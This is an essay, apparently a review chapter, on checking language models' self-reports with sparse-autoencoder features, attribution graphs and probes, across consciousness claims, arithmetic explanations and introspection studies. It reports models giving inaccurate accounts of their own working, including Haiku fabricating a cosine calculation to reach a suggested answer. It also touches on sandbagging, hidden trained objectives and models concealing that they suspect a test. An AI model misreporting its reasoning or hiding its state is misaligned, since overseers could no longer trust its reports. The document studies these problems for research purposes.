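The best-known use of SAE features to judge a self-report concerns consciousness. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told models to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked what direct subjective experience they had, if any. Seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models described an experience in 66 to 100 percent of trials. After control prompts, which included writing about Roman history and generating ideas about consciousness, six of the seven did so in at most 2 percent of trials. The exception, Claude 4 Opus, described an experience every time even when asked the question without a preceding prompt.

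Berg and colleagues tested whether the models were playing a role by steering features in Llama 3.3 70B, for which the company Goodfire offered an SAE. They picked features with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After the self-referential prompt, they asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" In each trial they steered two to four of the features together. Llama answered yes in 96 percent of 50 trials when they suppressed the features and in 16 percent of 50 trials when they amplified them. Steering six features one at a time produced the same pattern.

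The researchers argued that if the claims of experience were a performance, amplifying roleplay should have produced more of them. It produced fewer, so they suggested that the denials might be the performance. They didn't conclude that Llama is conscious. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers was 44 percent with the features suppressed and 20 percent with them amplified. Steering produced no claims of experience after any of the control prompts. It also had little effect on most kinds of content that models learn to avoid, which is evidence against the idea that suppression simply switches off a model's training. Toxicity was a partial exception, with an average rating of 1.00 under suppression and 2.05 under amplification on a five-point scale.

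The effect on Llama's answers is large, and with 50 trials on each side it isn't sampling noise. Whether it has anything to do with honesty depends on whether the feature labels are accurate. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging*, a post about detecting models that underperform on purpose, describes Goodfire's feature list for this model as automatically labelled. One label in the experiment was "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". If amplifying that feature had made Llama conceal its artificial nature, it should have claimed to be human or avoided the subject. In the sample answers under amplification, however, Llama repeatedly says that it is a machine or a program.

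Those answers suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the features represent pretence as a topic. In some answers, Llama calls its words a fabrication or describes itself as a machine built to maintain an illusion of awareness. Amplifying the features would put pretence into whatever the model is discussing, and a model that describes its awareness as pretended will deny being conscious. The affirmations under suppression are short, and several mostly echo the prompt, as in "Focus on the present state. Yes." The TruthfulQA result fits this explanation less neatly, though amplifying deception as a topic might well make the model's answers worse. That result also compares suppression with amplification, so it doesn't show that suppression made Llama more truthful than it normally is.

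Deception features could mislead even if they do track lying. *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* observes that models speak like humans by default, and a human who denied being conscious would usually be lying. A model's denial could therefore activate these features because it resembles a human lie, whether or not the model is conscious.

In their discussion of limitations, Berg and colleagues also suggest that models may take the language of experience from human writing without representing it as a performance. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that this is what happens. The roleplay features would then have nothing to act on, which would explain why suppressing them doesn't remove the claims, but not why amplifying them does. *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026), a draft on roleplay theories of language models, finds it unclear what the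 various theories predict. If so, a failed prediction about roleplay features rules out only some of them.

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, used a different tool: classifiers trained to read from a model's activations what it takes to be true, as distinct from what it is about to say. They found no clear evidence that models' denials of sentience are insincere. A self-referential prompt like Berg's had some effect in other models too, raising the average probability of answering yes to questions about the model's own sentience from 0.22 to 0.45 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.05 to 0.31 in Qwen3-32B. But most of the increase came from a few questions, such as whether the model can attend to its own mental states. For Llama, the classifier's estimate of what the model believed rose only from 0.20 to 0.22.

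Kaiser and Enderby didn't steer any features, so their study isn't a replication of the main experiment. They suggest the two results may be compatible, because steering could change what a model believes about itself. Llama would then be sincere both when it denies having experience and when it claims to have it. They propose testing this directly by running their classifiers on a steered model.

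Berg and colleagues also report no trials with randomly chosen features, which is a more basic gap in their evidence. Their statistics show that suppressing these features has a different effect from amplifying them, but the same might be true of some unrelated features. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) includes such a control. It uses transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate part of a model's computation. It also steers random groups with the same number of features as the deception group, and counts the deception group's effect as significant only if it differs clearly from the effects of the random groups.

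The yes-or-no question needs a control as well. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested whether steering makes models say yes in general. It didn't do so on 20 factual questions to which the answer was normally no, but the models said yes far more often to absurd questions closer to the subject of the experiment. The absence of affirmations after Berg's control prompts is therefore only partly reassuring. It would help to know whether a steered Llama, after the self-referential prompt, also says yes to absurd questions about itself, such as whether it is asleep or made of glass.

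Other writers have already relied on the label. *Claude and performative uncertainty* calls models' claims of experience honest because models make them more often when "the machinery of deception" is turned off, then argues that Claude's professed uncertainty about its own experience is feigned. It acknowledges that the steering was done only on Llama and asks Anthropic to repeat it on Claude. But repeating it with similarly labelled features would leave the same doubt about what those features represent.

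### Features that hold up

Some features have passed much harder tests than a good simulation score. The standard example is a feature in an Anthropic model that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping it to a high value makes the model write about the bridge across a wide range of prompts. *Case Study* counts it among the strong features, which reappear in separate training runs, steer the output as their labels predict and point towards words that fit those labels. Even for strong features, the clear effects tend to come at five to ten times the normal strength, so it's unclear what the features do in ordinary use. A bridge is also easier to label than deception, because it's much clearer what would count as a mistake.

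Features can also influence how a model talks about itself. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked three small models questions such as what fascinates them, and each kept returning to its own narrow vocabulary, which for Qwen came from the philosophy of mind. In each model, suppressing one feature cut this vocabulary to between 9 and 40 percent of its usual rate. The direction of a change mattered as well as its size. Suppressing three of Qwen's features together replaced the content of some answers with placeholder text in 7 of 72 cases, while random directions that distorted the activations equally did so in 6 of 2,400. No single feature had this effect on unrelated tasks such as a soup recipe, so even for these features, the individual labels didn't predict the effect of suppressing them together.

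The most useful replication for checking self-reports may be of features that indicate whether a model knows a particular person, place or work. Researchers first found these features in Gemma 2, where steering with them could make the model invent facts about unknown names or refuse to answer about known ones. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for them in Qwen3.6-27B, a model more than ten times larger. The best single feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81, which means it correctly ranks a random pair of one known and one unknown name 81 percent of the time. As in Gemma, the signal was strongest in the middle layers. A researcher could reasonably use such a feature to check a model's claim that it has never heard of someone.

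The causal evidence for the finding was weaker. Vicentino also tested whether steering could make the model less prone to hallucinate (invent facts), and concluded that steering several features together induces hallucinations instead. An ordinary probe, with an AUROC of 0.89, did at least as well as the single feature at telling known names from unknown ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

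Broader evaluations from 2025, which Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen summarise, reached similar conclusions. Wu and colleagues found that simple methods steer models better than SAEs do. Kantamneni and colleagues found no advantage in building probes from SAE features, and Karvonen and colleagues found that better scores on the usual SAE measures didn't lead to better performance on practical tasks. A researcher who can already name a state and find examples of it now has little reason to prefer an SAE feature to a plain probe as the reference. The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, and auditors have used them to help uncover an objective that a model's developers had deliberately trained it to hide.

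## What does an attribution graph leave out?

A list of active features can support or contradict a model's claim about what it noticed. A claim about how it reached an answer is harder to check, because checking it requires knowing how the features affected one another. An attribution graph maps those effects for one output, usually a single token. But it maps an altered copy of the model, and researchers simplify the graph before they read it. A correct self-report may therefore describe something missing from the graph.

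### How researchers build a graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. They first replaced each model's MLPs (the parts of its layers other than attention) with a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates what the MLPs do to an activation. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later layer.

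The largest transcoders imitated the MLPs imperfectly, with a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent for the small model and 21.7 percent for Haiku. When the researchers replaced all the small model's MLPs with transcoders, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. They tested only prompts where the original was right but less than 80 percent confident, which left out the easiest words. Barez and colleagues still quote the 50 percent figure in their 2026 survey.

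To explain the model's output on a particular prompt, researchers therefore correct the copy for that prompt. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original MLP's, they add an error node that supplies the difference. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from earlier ones, at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. The corrections would produce this match whatever the transcoder had learned, so it isn't evidence that the copy and the original work in the same way.

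Once attention is fixed, one feature's effect on another is a multiplication:

contribution of *s* to *t* = strength of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

A feature's input is the sum of the contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens and error nodes, so researchers can start at the output and work backwards. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A program prunes the graph to the nodes with the most influence on the output, and people then group nodes that seem to have the same function. In a graph for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues grouped three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered there.

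### What goes missing

Error nodes have no inputs, so tracing stops there. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much is lost. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens instead of error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced from the prompt to the output without meeting an error node. A representative graph for the small model scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. The replacement score is lower because gaps accumulate. If errors supplied 20 percent of the input at each of three steps, only 0.8³, or 51 percent, of the influence would be traceable. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for building these graphs, reports about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, both very small models.

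An attribution graph can leave out much more when the prompt is unusual. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the request were error nodes, and the graph couldn't show what led Haiku to refuse.

Even high scores would not show that the copy computes its answers as the original does. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how closely a transcoder matches the MLPs' outputs from how closely the whole copy behaves like the original. It finds that the two can differ, and it counts the replacement score, despite its name, as a measure of the first. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether a model and its corrected copy work alike by making the same change to both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably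 over the following layers.

Attribution graphs also leave out why a model attends to particular words, because they treat its attention patterns as fixed. For example, Haiku can complete "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with *Sally*. The graph traces this completion to the earlier *Sally*. Haiku presumably attended to that word because it also followed *Aunt*, but the graph doesn't show this. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows option B reaching the output but not how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. If Haiku said that it chose B because the war ended in 1945, the graph would provide no evidence for or against that explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this problem made their graphs "essentially useless".

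The graphs also show only active features, but sometimes it matters that a feature is inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are on by default, but familiar names suppress them. It answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because those features are inactive, and the graph normally leaves them out.

Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. In one acronym graph, cutting the nodes from 236 to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. The published diagrams also leave out parts that the researchers considered obvious, such as features that indicate only that a prompt is about mathematics, and the researchers chose not to measure how much of the behaviour the remaining parts explain. Grouping the nodes also depends on judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it and found no method good enough,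 though *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed one that reduces the manual work.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and estimated that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. So if a model reports a step that is missing from its graph, that is weak evidence against the report. A step that appears in the graph and conflicts with the report is better evidence, if an experiment on the original model confirms it.

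### From Austin to Sacramento

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Haiku completes the two-step prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with *Austin*. In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues traced, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce *Austin*. The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

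The researchers then changed these features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the ones for naming a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered *Sacramento*. It would probably not have done so unless the replaced features represented the state and Haiku used them to find the capital. If Haiku had explained that it first worked out which state Dallas is in, this experiment would support the explanation, although the explanation would be incomplete because it left out the shortcut.

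The experiment partly avoids the copy's problems because the original model produces *Sacramento*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a copy that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear. But it also points out that the features researchers change still belong to the transcoder. The "Texas" they remove may be only part of how Haiku represents the state, or may include something else.

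Some of the apparent confirmation also comes from how the experiments are set up. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, with attention fixed, the first link from a changed feature to the next is nearly certain to behave as the graph predicts. Only the later links and the final answer therefore really test the graph. They often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its normal strength, because setting it to zero changed too little, and they usually reported results for the layers where the effect was largest. Such an experiment can show that a step can change the answer, but not how much the step contributed in the ordinary run. In a broader check on 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and found a correlation of 0.72 between the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another and the measured effect.

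### Did Claude carry the one?

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it said it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens.

The graph instead shows two parallel paths. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers describe nothing in the graph that represents a carried 1.

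The labels in this graph are unusually trustworthy because the researchers could record when each feature was active across all 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. This exposed mistakes they had made when labeling features from ordinary text, such as labeling a feature for 6 plus 9 as a general feature for sums ending in 5.

In one intervention, suppressing the features for a final 6 made Haiku answer 98, which has the last digit of 9 plus 9. Suppressing the features for a final 9 made it answer 91, though by the same logic it should have answered 92. The first result doesn't count against carrying, because a model that treated 36 as 39 and then carried the one would also get 98. The feature for 6 plus 9 also helps Haiku predict the year in a journal citation. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed 1995 to 1998, but this experiment has the same weakness because both sums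 need a carry.

The separation between the paths is better evidence. Suppressing the last-digit features left the rough-size path mostly intact, and suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. Column addition does not use an estimate of the whole sum, so Haiku's explanation omits something that contributed to its answer.

Studies of other models using other methods make this kind of parallel arithmetic more plausible. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that they add by manipulating it. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a part of Llama 3.1 8B that computes several remainders at once. For 6 + 8, it computes the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers, which together identify 14. Goodfire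 could change the model's answers by changing its representations of these remainders, but only by making them many times stronger than normal. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found largely independent circuits for different digit positions and suggested that separate mechanisms handle carries.

Some models do contain information about carries. The probes in *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) detected them with nearly 100 percent accuracy by layer 19. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) explains digits that are wrong by one as errors in an internal carry, assuming that the model adds the digits themselves correctly. But a carry is easy to confuse with the answer. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a search for a "carry the one" variable in a Llama model by copying activations from one addition problem to another. The search seemed to find the variable in the middle layers,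 but in those problems the presence of a carry was perfectly correlated with the tens digit of the answer. On random problems without this correlation, the search failed completely.

To confirm Haiku's account, a researcher would have to find a state that represents the carry separately from the answer, and show that switching it off changes the answer from 95 to 85. A simpler test would replace the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 1 plus 1, which needs no carry. Haiku should then answer 82 if it carries, because the tens are just 3 plus 5, and 92 if it combines a last digit with a rough estimate of the sum. Without such a test, the graph can't rule out a carry that acts through attention or is contained in an error node. Haiku's account is probably wrong about the main route to the answer, but whether it carried at all is still unknown.

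The report may also answer a different question from the graph. "How did you get that?" can be a request for the working that justifies an answer, and Haiku's working is correct. Language models do carry when they write out a sum. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examined 202 written solutions to 101 addition problems and found 195 passages that explicitly add a carry from an earlier column. A model that had written its working first could truthfully say that it carried the one. But Haiku gave a one-word answer with no written working, and its report described steps it had supposedly taken before answering. As an account of how Haiku reached that answer, the report is at best incomplete.

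Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add in a different way. That is plausible, but their graph doesn't test it, because they traced the graph from the answer, 95, and not from any word of the explanation.

### Tracing the report itself

Researchers can start an attribution graph at a word in a model's report, and Lindsey and colleagues did something close to this with written reasoning. They gave Haiku a problem that involved the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out, and told it that somebody had calculated the final answer as 4. Haiku wrote down 0.8 for the cosine. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the suggested 4 and the next step of the problem, multiplying by 5. Haiku had divided 4 by 5 and presented the result as a calculation of the cosine. When the researchers changed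 the suggested answer, Haiku changed its working to reach the new one. In a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that Haiku did calculate the root, and it got the root right whatever answer they suggested.

The two cases show that tracing can sometimes distinguish the reasoning a model actually did from reasoning it invented. They were easy cases, since the researchers had a clear guess about what they would find. The graph also didn't show why Haiku used the hint at all, because that depends on attention.

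*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces a model's reports about its own internal state. The researchers injected concepts such as bread into Gemma3-27B's activations and asked the model whether it noticed. Gemma said yes in about 39 percent of trials with an injection. With the standard prompt, it never said yes when there was no injection. This makes its reports more useful to study than those of the much smaller Gemma model with the eleven "introspective" features, because the smaller model often gave false alarms.

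The paper describes two groups of features behind the answer. "Gate" features promote *No* and are most active when there is no injection. "Evidence carriers" become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the 200 strongest gates to their levels without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Copying the gates' levels from injected trials into trials with no injection made Gemma falsely report an injection up to 25.1 percent of the time.

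The experiments count against the simplest version of the explanation that an injection just makes the model more likely to say yes. Resetting the 200 features that most promoted *Yes* made no meaningful difference. For pairs of easily detected concepts, the researchers also injected the difference between the two vectors, first in one direction and then in the other. Gemma detected both injections in 23.3 percent of pairs, whereas a single direction for *Yes* could account for at most one detection per pair. A subtler explanation has more support. The paper cites work by Lederman and Mahowald suggesting that models partly infer an injection from how unlikely the preceding text now seems, which would make some of the reports inferences from the text.

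An attribution graph pruned to a few dozen nodes would leave out nearly all of this circuit's evidence carriers. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and the researchers had to reset 441,000 to bring detection down from 38.6 to 13.8 percent.

It also suggests that Gemma's *No* is weaker evidence than its *Yes*. *No* is the default, and some injections don't suppress the gates enough to change it. Gemma never detected an injection of "monuments", for example. If half of all trials have an injection, a *No* lowers the probability of an injection only from 50 to about 38 percent. Some of these misses come from learned refusals. With a weaker injection, removing the direction associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false reports from 0 to 7.3 percent.

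### Weighing a report by its cause

If tracing can show what produces a report, it might also show how strong the report is as evidence. A report is evidence for a state to the extent that the model is more likely to make it when the state is present than when it is absent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined "super-spartans", people who have trained themselves never to show pain. They would deny being in pain whether or not they were, so their denials are not evidence either way. A model's claim to be conscious would be equally uninformative if the model had learned to repeat such claims from human writing regardless of its own state. If tracing ruled out that explanation, the claim would deserve more weight.

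A report learned in training can still depend on the model's state, so its origin alone is no reason to dismiss it. Gemma's gates barely function before the training that turns the model into an assistant, but afterwards they respond to injections. The kind of training also matters. In OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers published each stage of its training, the version trained to imitate sample answers reported injections more often when there were none. The next version, trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, could tell the difference, so its answers did depend on its state.

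Tracing a self-report back to an internal state also requires a researcher to recognise that state. This was easy with the injections because the experimenters had put them there. If a claim of consciousness led back to a group of features, a researcher would still have to decide whether those features represented experience itself or only the topic of experience, and there is no agreed way to do that. Finding a path that leads to imitation would also not rule out another path through the error nodes or attention.

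A graph also explains only one token of one answer, and Lindsey and colleagues say that even a successful one usually takes an hour or two to understand. To test whether a report depends on a state, researchers need to compare many cases, including some where the state is absent. To find out why Haiku said "carried", they would need to trace that word and then do the same for sums that Haiku had solved in different ways. Comparing sums with and without a carry wouldn't be enough, because Haiku could tell from the digits whether a sum needs one and get every report right without any access to how it had reached the answer.

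## What does it mean when a probe finds a state the model does not report?

Attribution graphs take too long to read to be practical for checking more than a few self-reports. A researcher who already knows which state to look for can use a probe instead. It scores each activation almost instantly, so it can check thousands of self-reports. Suppose a probe meant to detect when a model suspects it is being tested gives a high score, but the model says it suspected nothing. Whether the model's answer is false depends on what the probe learned to detect and how, if at all, the model used that information.

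### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation *h* by a learned weight, adds up the results and an offset *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−score))

Training adjusts the weights and the offset until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples, usually with a preference for small weights.

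Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 when the model suspects a test and 0 otherwise. The second is 3 when the prompt is a multiple-choice question and 0 otherwise. A researcher trains a probe to tell test prompts from ordinary conversations, but every test prompt in the training set happens to be a multiple-choice question. All the test prompts then produce the activation (1, 3), and all the conversations produce (0, 0). The second number differs three times as much between the two groups, so it gets three times the weight. Weights of 0.8 and 2.4 with an offset of −4 would fit well:

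| Prompt | Does the model suspect a test? | Activation | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice test | Yes | (1, 3) | 4 | 98% |
| Ordinary conversation | No | (0, 0) | −4 | 2% |
| Multiple-choice homework | No | (0, 3) | 3.2 | 96% |
| Test disguised as a conversation | Yes | (1, 0) | −3.2 | 4% |

The probe makes no mistakes on the kinds of prompt it was trained on, but it gets the homework and the disguised test wrong because it mostly detects multiple-choice questions. If the model truthfully said that it suspected nothing about the homework, the probe would wrongly indicate that it did. As with an ambiguous feature label, more examples of the original kinds wouldn't help. The researcher would have to add multiple-choice questions that the model doesn't suspect. Real probes can fail in the same way. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026)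 cites work by Sahoo and colleagues showing that highly accurate probes can exploit the format of a task.

### Present, used and reportable

Even a probe trained on a good contrast shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it or can report it.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared what a probe could find with what a model could report. They gave nine numbered sentences to OLMo 3 32B, an open model, and added a vector to its activations at every word of one sentence. They asked the model which sentence they had altered, and trained a probe to answer the same question from the activation at the last token of the prompt. OLMo's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training, so the researchers could repeat the comparison at each stage.

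With a strong injection at the first layer, the probe found the right sentence 98.3 percent of the time after the model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens. The model's own answers were right 11.1 percent of the time, the same as guessing among nine sentences. In the finished base model, the probe scored 99.1 percent and the model 89.6 percent. The information was therefore present long before the model could report it.

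The probe beat chance even on the network's initial random weights, where it was right 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent for a probe trained on shuffled labels. In three other random networks, with a stronger injection and no question in the prompt, a probe reading a token more than 250 tokens after the altered sentence still identified that sentence 21.5 percent of the time. Attention carries traces of an added vector to later positions even when the weights are random, so a probe can find a state in a network that has no knowledge to conceal.

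A low probe score is also weak evidence that information is missing. When Rubin and colleagues removed the sentence numbering from new text, the accuracy of probes trained on the random networks fell from 20.6–28.9 percent to roughly chance. Removing the numbers also shortened the text, which may have contributed to the drop.

The size of the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's is hard to interpret because each probe learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model got no examples. The gap also depends on where the injection goes. In the finished model, moving the injection from the first layer to layer 6, at the same relative strength, lowered the probe's accuracy to 83.1 percent and the model's to 37.7 percent. A researcher who had tried only layer 6 might have concluded that the model was generally poor at this task.

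*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* found a similar gap in eight finished models, whose yes-or-no answers about whether anything had changed were no better than guessing. In the two models with the most carefully calibrated interventions, probes detected them with 95.8 and 75.0 percent accuracy. Probes at later layers, up to the last one before the answer, made no errors on new trials. A model fine-tuned to report such interventions classified all 100 real and all 100 sham trials correctly, so the question was answerable. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but was noticeably less confident when there had been an intervention. Whether a model can report something may therefore depend on how a researcher asks.

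Models can also use information that they can't report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. They assigned each character random preferences over five attributes, such as noise and price, and included the choices in the training data but not the preferences. Partway through training, the preferences implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the assigned ones, but at only 0.25 with the preferences it reported. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything.

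Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the reports improved because the preferences had moved to earlier layers, where the model's existing machinery for putting things into words could reach them. When they removed the fine-tuning layer by layer, the later version lost its preferences five to six layers earlier than the first version. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, reported its preferences poorly when they fine-tuned all 40 layers, but much better when they fine-tuned only the first 10, 15 or 20. These results are good evidence that the location of the preferences affects how well the model reports them, but they don't identify the machinery involved.

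They also built 32 pairs of models that made equally good choices, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. The parts of the fine-tuning that mattered for choosing were more similar to the parts that mattered for reporting in the accurate reporters (average cosine similarity 0.34) than in the inaccurate ones (0.08). A measure like this could help researchers judge a report without knowing the right answer. However, all the accurate reporters were built on the later version of the model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so some other difference between the versions may contribute to the gap.

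These cases suggest several ways to read a model's denial that it suspected a test. Test prompts and ordinary prompts differ in wording, and activations carry information about wording, so a probe may be able to tell them apart even if the model never concluded that it was being tested. The denial would then be true. If the model did conclude that it was being tested and behaved differently as a result, the denial is false, but it may be a mistake like the one Qwen3-32B made about its preferences. To call it a lie, a researcher would also need evidence that the model could have reported the suspicion.

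### Does the model use what the probe finds?

An older check tests whether a probe's accuracy comes from its own training rather than from what the language model represents. Hewitt and Liang proposed this check, called a control task, in 2019 for probes that read grammatical properties of words. A researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The language model cannot have learned the random labels, so a high score would mean that the probe can memorise the label for each word. If a probe scored 95 percent on parts of speech and 90 percent on random labels, most of its success on parts of speech could come from memorising.

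The shuffled labels in Rubin and colleagues' experiment have a similar purpose, but their probe passed that check even on a network with random weights. A control task can help establish that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

A more direct test is to remove the information and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. According to Tiwari and colleagues, amnesic probing, a 2021 method of this kind, showed that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how important the information is to the model's task. In their own study, they apply the idea to a truth probe. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and read its activations just before it answered "True" or "False".

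To see what the probe relied on, they used an SAE to break each activation into features. The part of the probe's score that depends on the activation is then approximately:

*z*₁(*w* · *d*₁) + *z*₂(*w* · *d*₂) + …

As before, *z* and *d* are a feature's strength and direction, and *w* · *d* measures how closely that direction aligns with the probe's weights. The researchers ranked all 16,384 features by this alignment, then ranked them again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in each feature.

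The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, although chance would give just two or three of the top 200. The researchers then removed features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 percent of answers, and removing 54 changed 27 percent. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6 percent of answers, and removing random sets changed 1 percent. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own score by 24 percent, compared with 5 percent for the shared features.

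Part of this difference arises because features had to rank high for influence on the answer to count as shared. The difference shrank when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The shared features then changed 12.2 percent of answers, and the probe-only features changed 8.5 percent. Still, a feature can matter much more to a probe than to the model's answer.

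Removing the shared features didn't make the model honest either, though it did change some answers. In a test with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True".

The probe was still useful for finding influential features. Ranking features by alignment alone ignores their activation, *z*, so a feature can rank high even if it is rarely active. Removing the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score changed 17.6 percent of answers, while removing the 16 best-aligned features changed 6.1 percent.

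When a model denies a state that a probe has apparently found, such as suspicion, removing the information the probe detected and running the task again would help more than using a second, more accurate probe. If the model still behaves the same way, it may not have been using that information, although other parts of the model may also have compensated for the removal.

### When the reference comes from the activations themselves

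All these comparisons need a label for the state. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, avoided the problem by calculating labels from the activations. They gave a model sentences describing moral or immoral acts, averaged its activations over each sentence to get *h̄*, and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction *w*:

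label = 1 if *w* · *h̄* > *θ*, and 0 otherwise

The threshold *θ* was the median, so about half the sentences got each label. Some directions came from probes trained to tell moral sentences from immoral ones. Others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and these often have no obvious meaning. This reference can't be wrong about the label, because the calculation defines the label.

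The model then saw up to a few hundred sentences with their labels and had to predict the label of a new sentence. The prompt described the label as "the score of the activation of your brain" and didn't say how to calculate it. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy improved with more examples but remained well below that of a classifier with full access to the activations. The model was best at predicting labels from the morality direction, and did better on components that explained more of the variation. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a limited part of their internal activity, but didn't claim that the experiment showed abilities beyond ordinary in-context learning (picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt).

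A model computes its activations from the text, so a label calculated from the activations may also be predictable from the text. If most sentences labelled 1 describe kind acts, anyone who notices the pattern can predict the next label without access to the model. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in two ways.

For the morality direction, the researchers shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The resulting direction was arbitrary, but it still assigned each sentence a label based on the model's activations. A model that could read its position along any direction should have been able to learn these labels too. But the tested model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always choosing the more common label.

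For the principal components, they trained probes on layer-0 inputs, the tokens' context-free starting vectors. They averaged these vectors over each sentence, so the probes had little information beyond which words the sentence contained. Given similar numbers of examples, the probes predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. The result was the same for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

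The layer-0 result weakens the argument that a model's accuracy shows introspection. If a simple calculation on the words does just as well, we would expect the same accuracy whether or not the model has any access to its own activations. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than somebody else could get from a process that takes as little computation.

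This doesn't show that Llama predicted the labels from the words. Two methods can be equally accurate but work differently, and a model might read its activations even when it doesn't need to. The result with shuffled labels is stronger evidence against a general ability to read activations, but shuffled labels may also be hard to learn. A few hundred examples aren't enough to identify an arbitrary direction among thousands of dimensions. After a reviewer raised this point, Singh and colleagues repeated the test with a Qwen model that could take enough examples, and it still did poorly. They don't rule out that an experiment of this type could demonstrate introspection.

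### Belief Dominance

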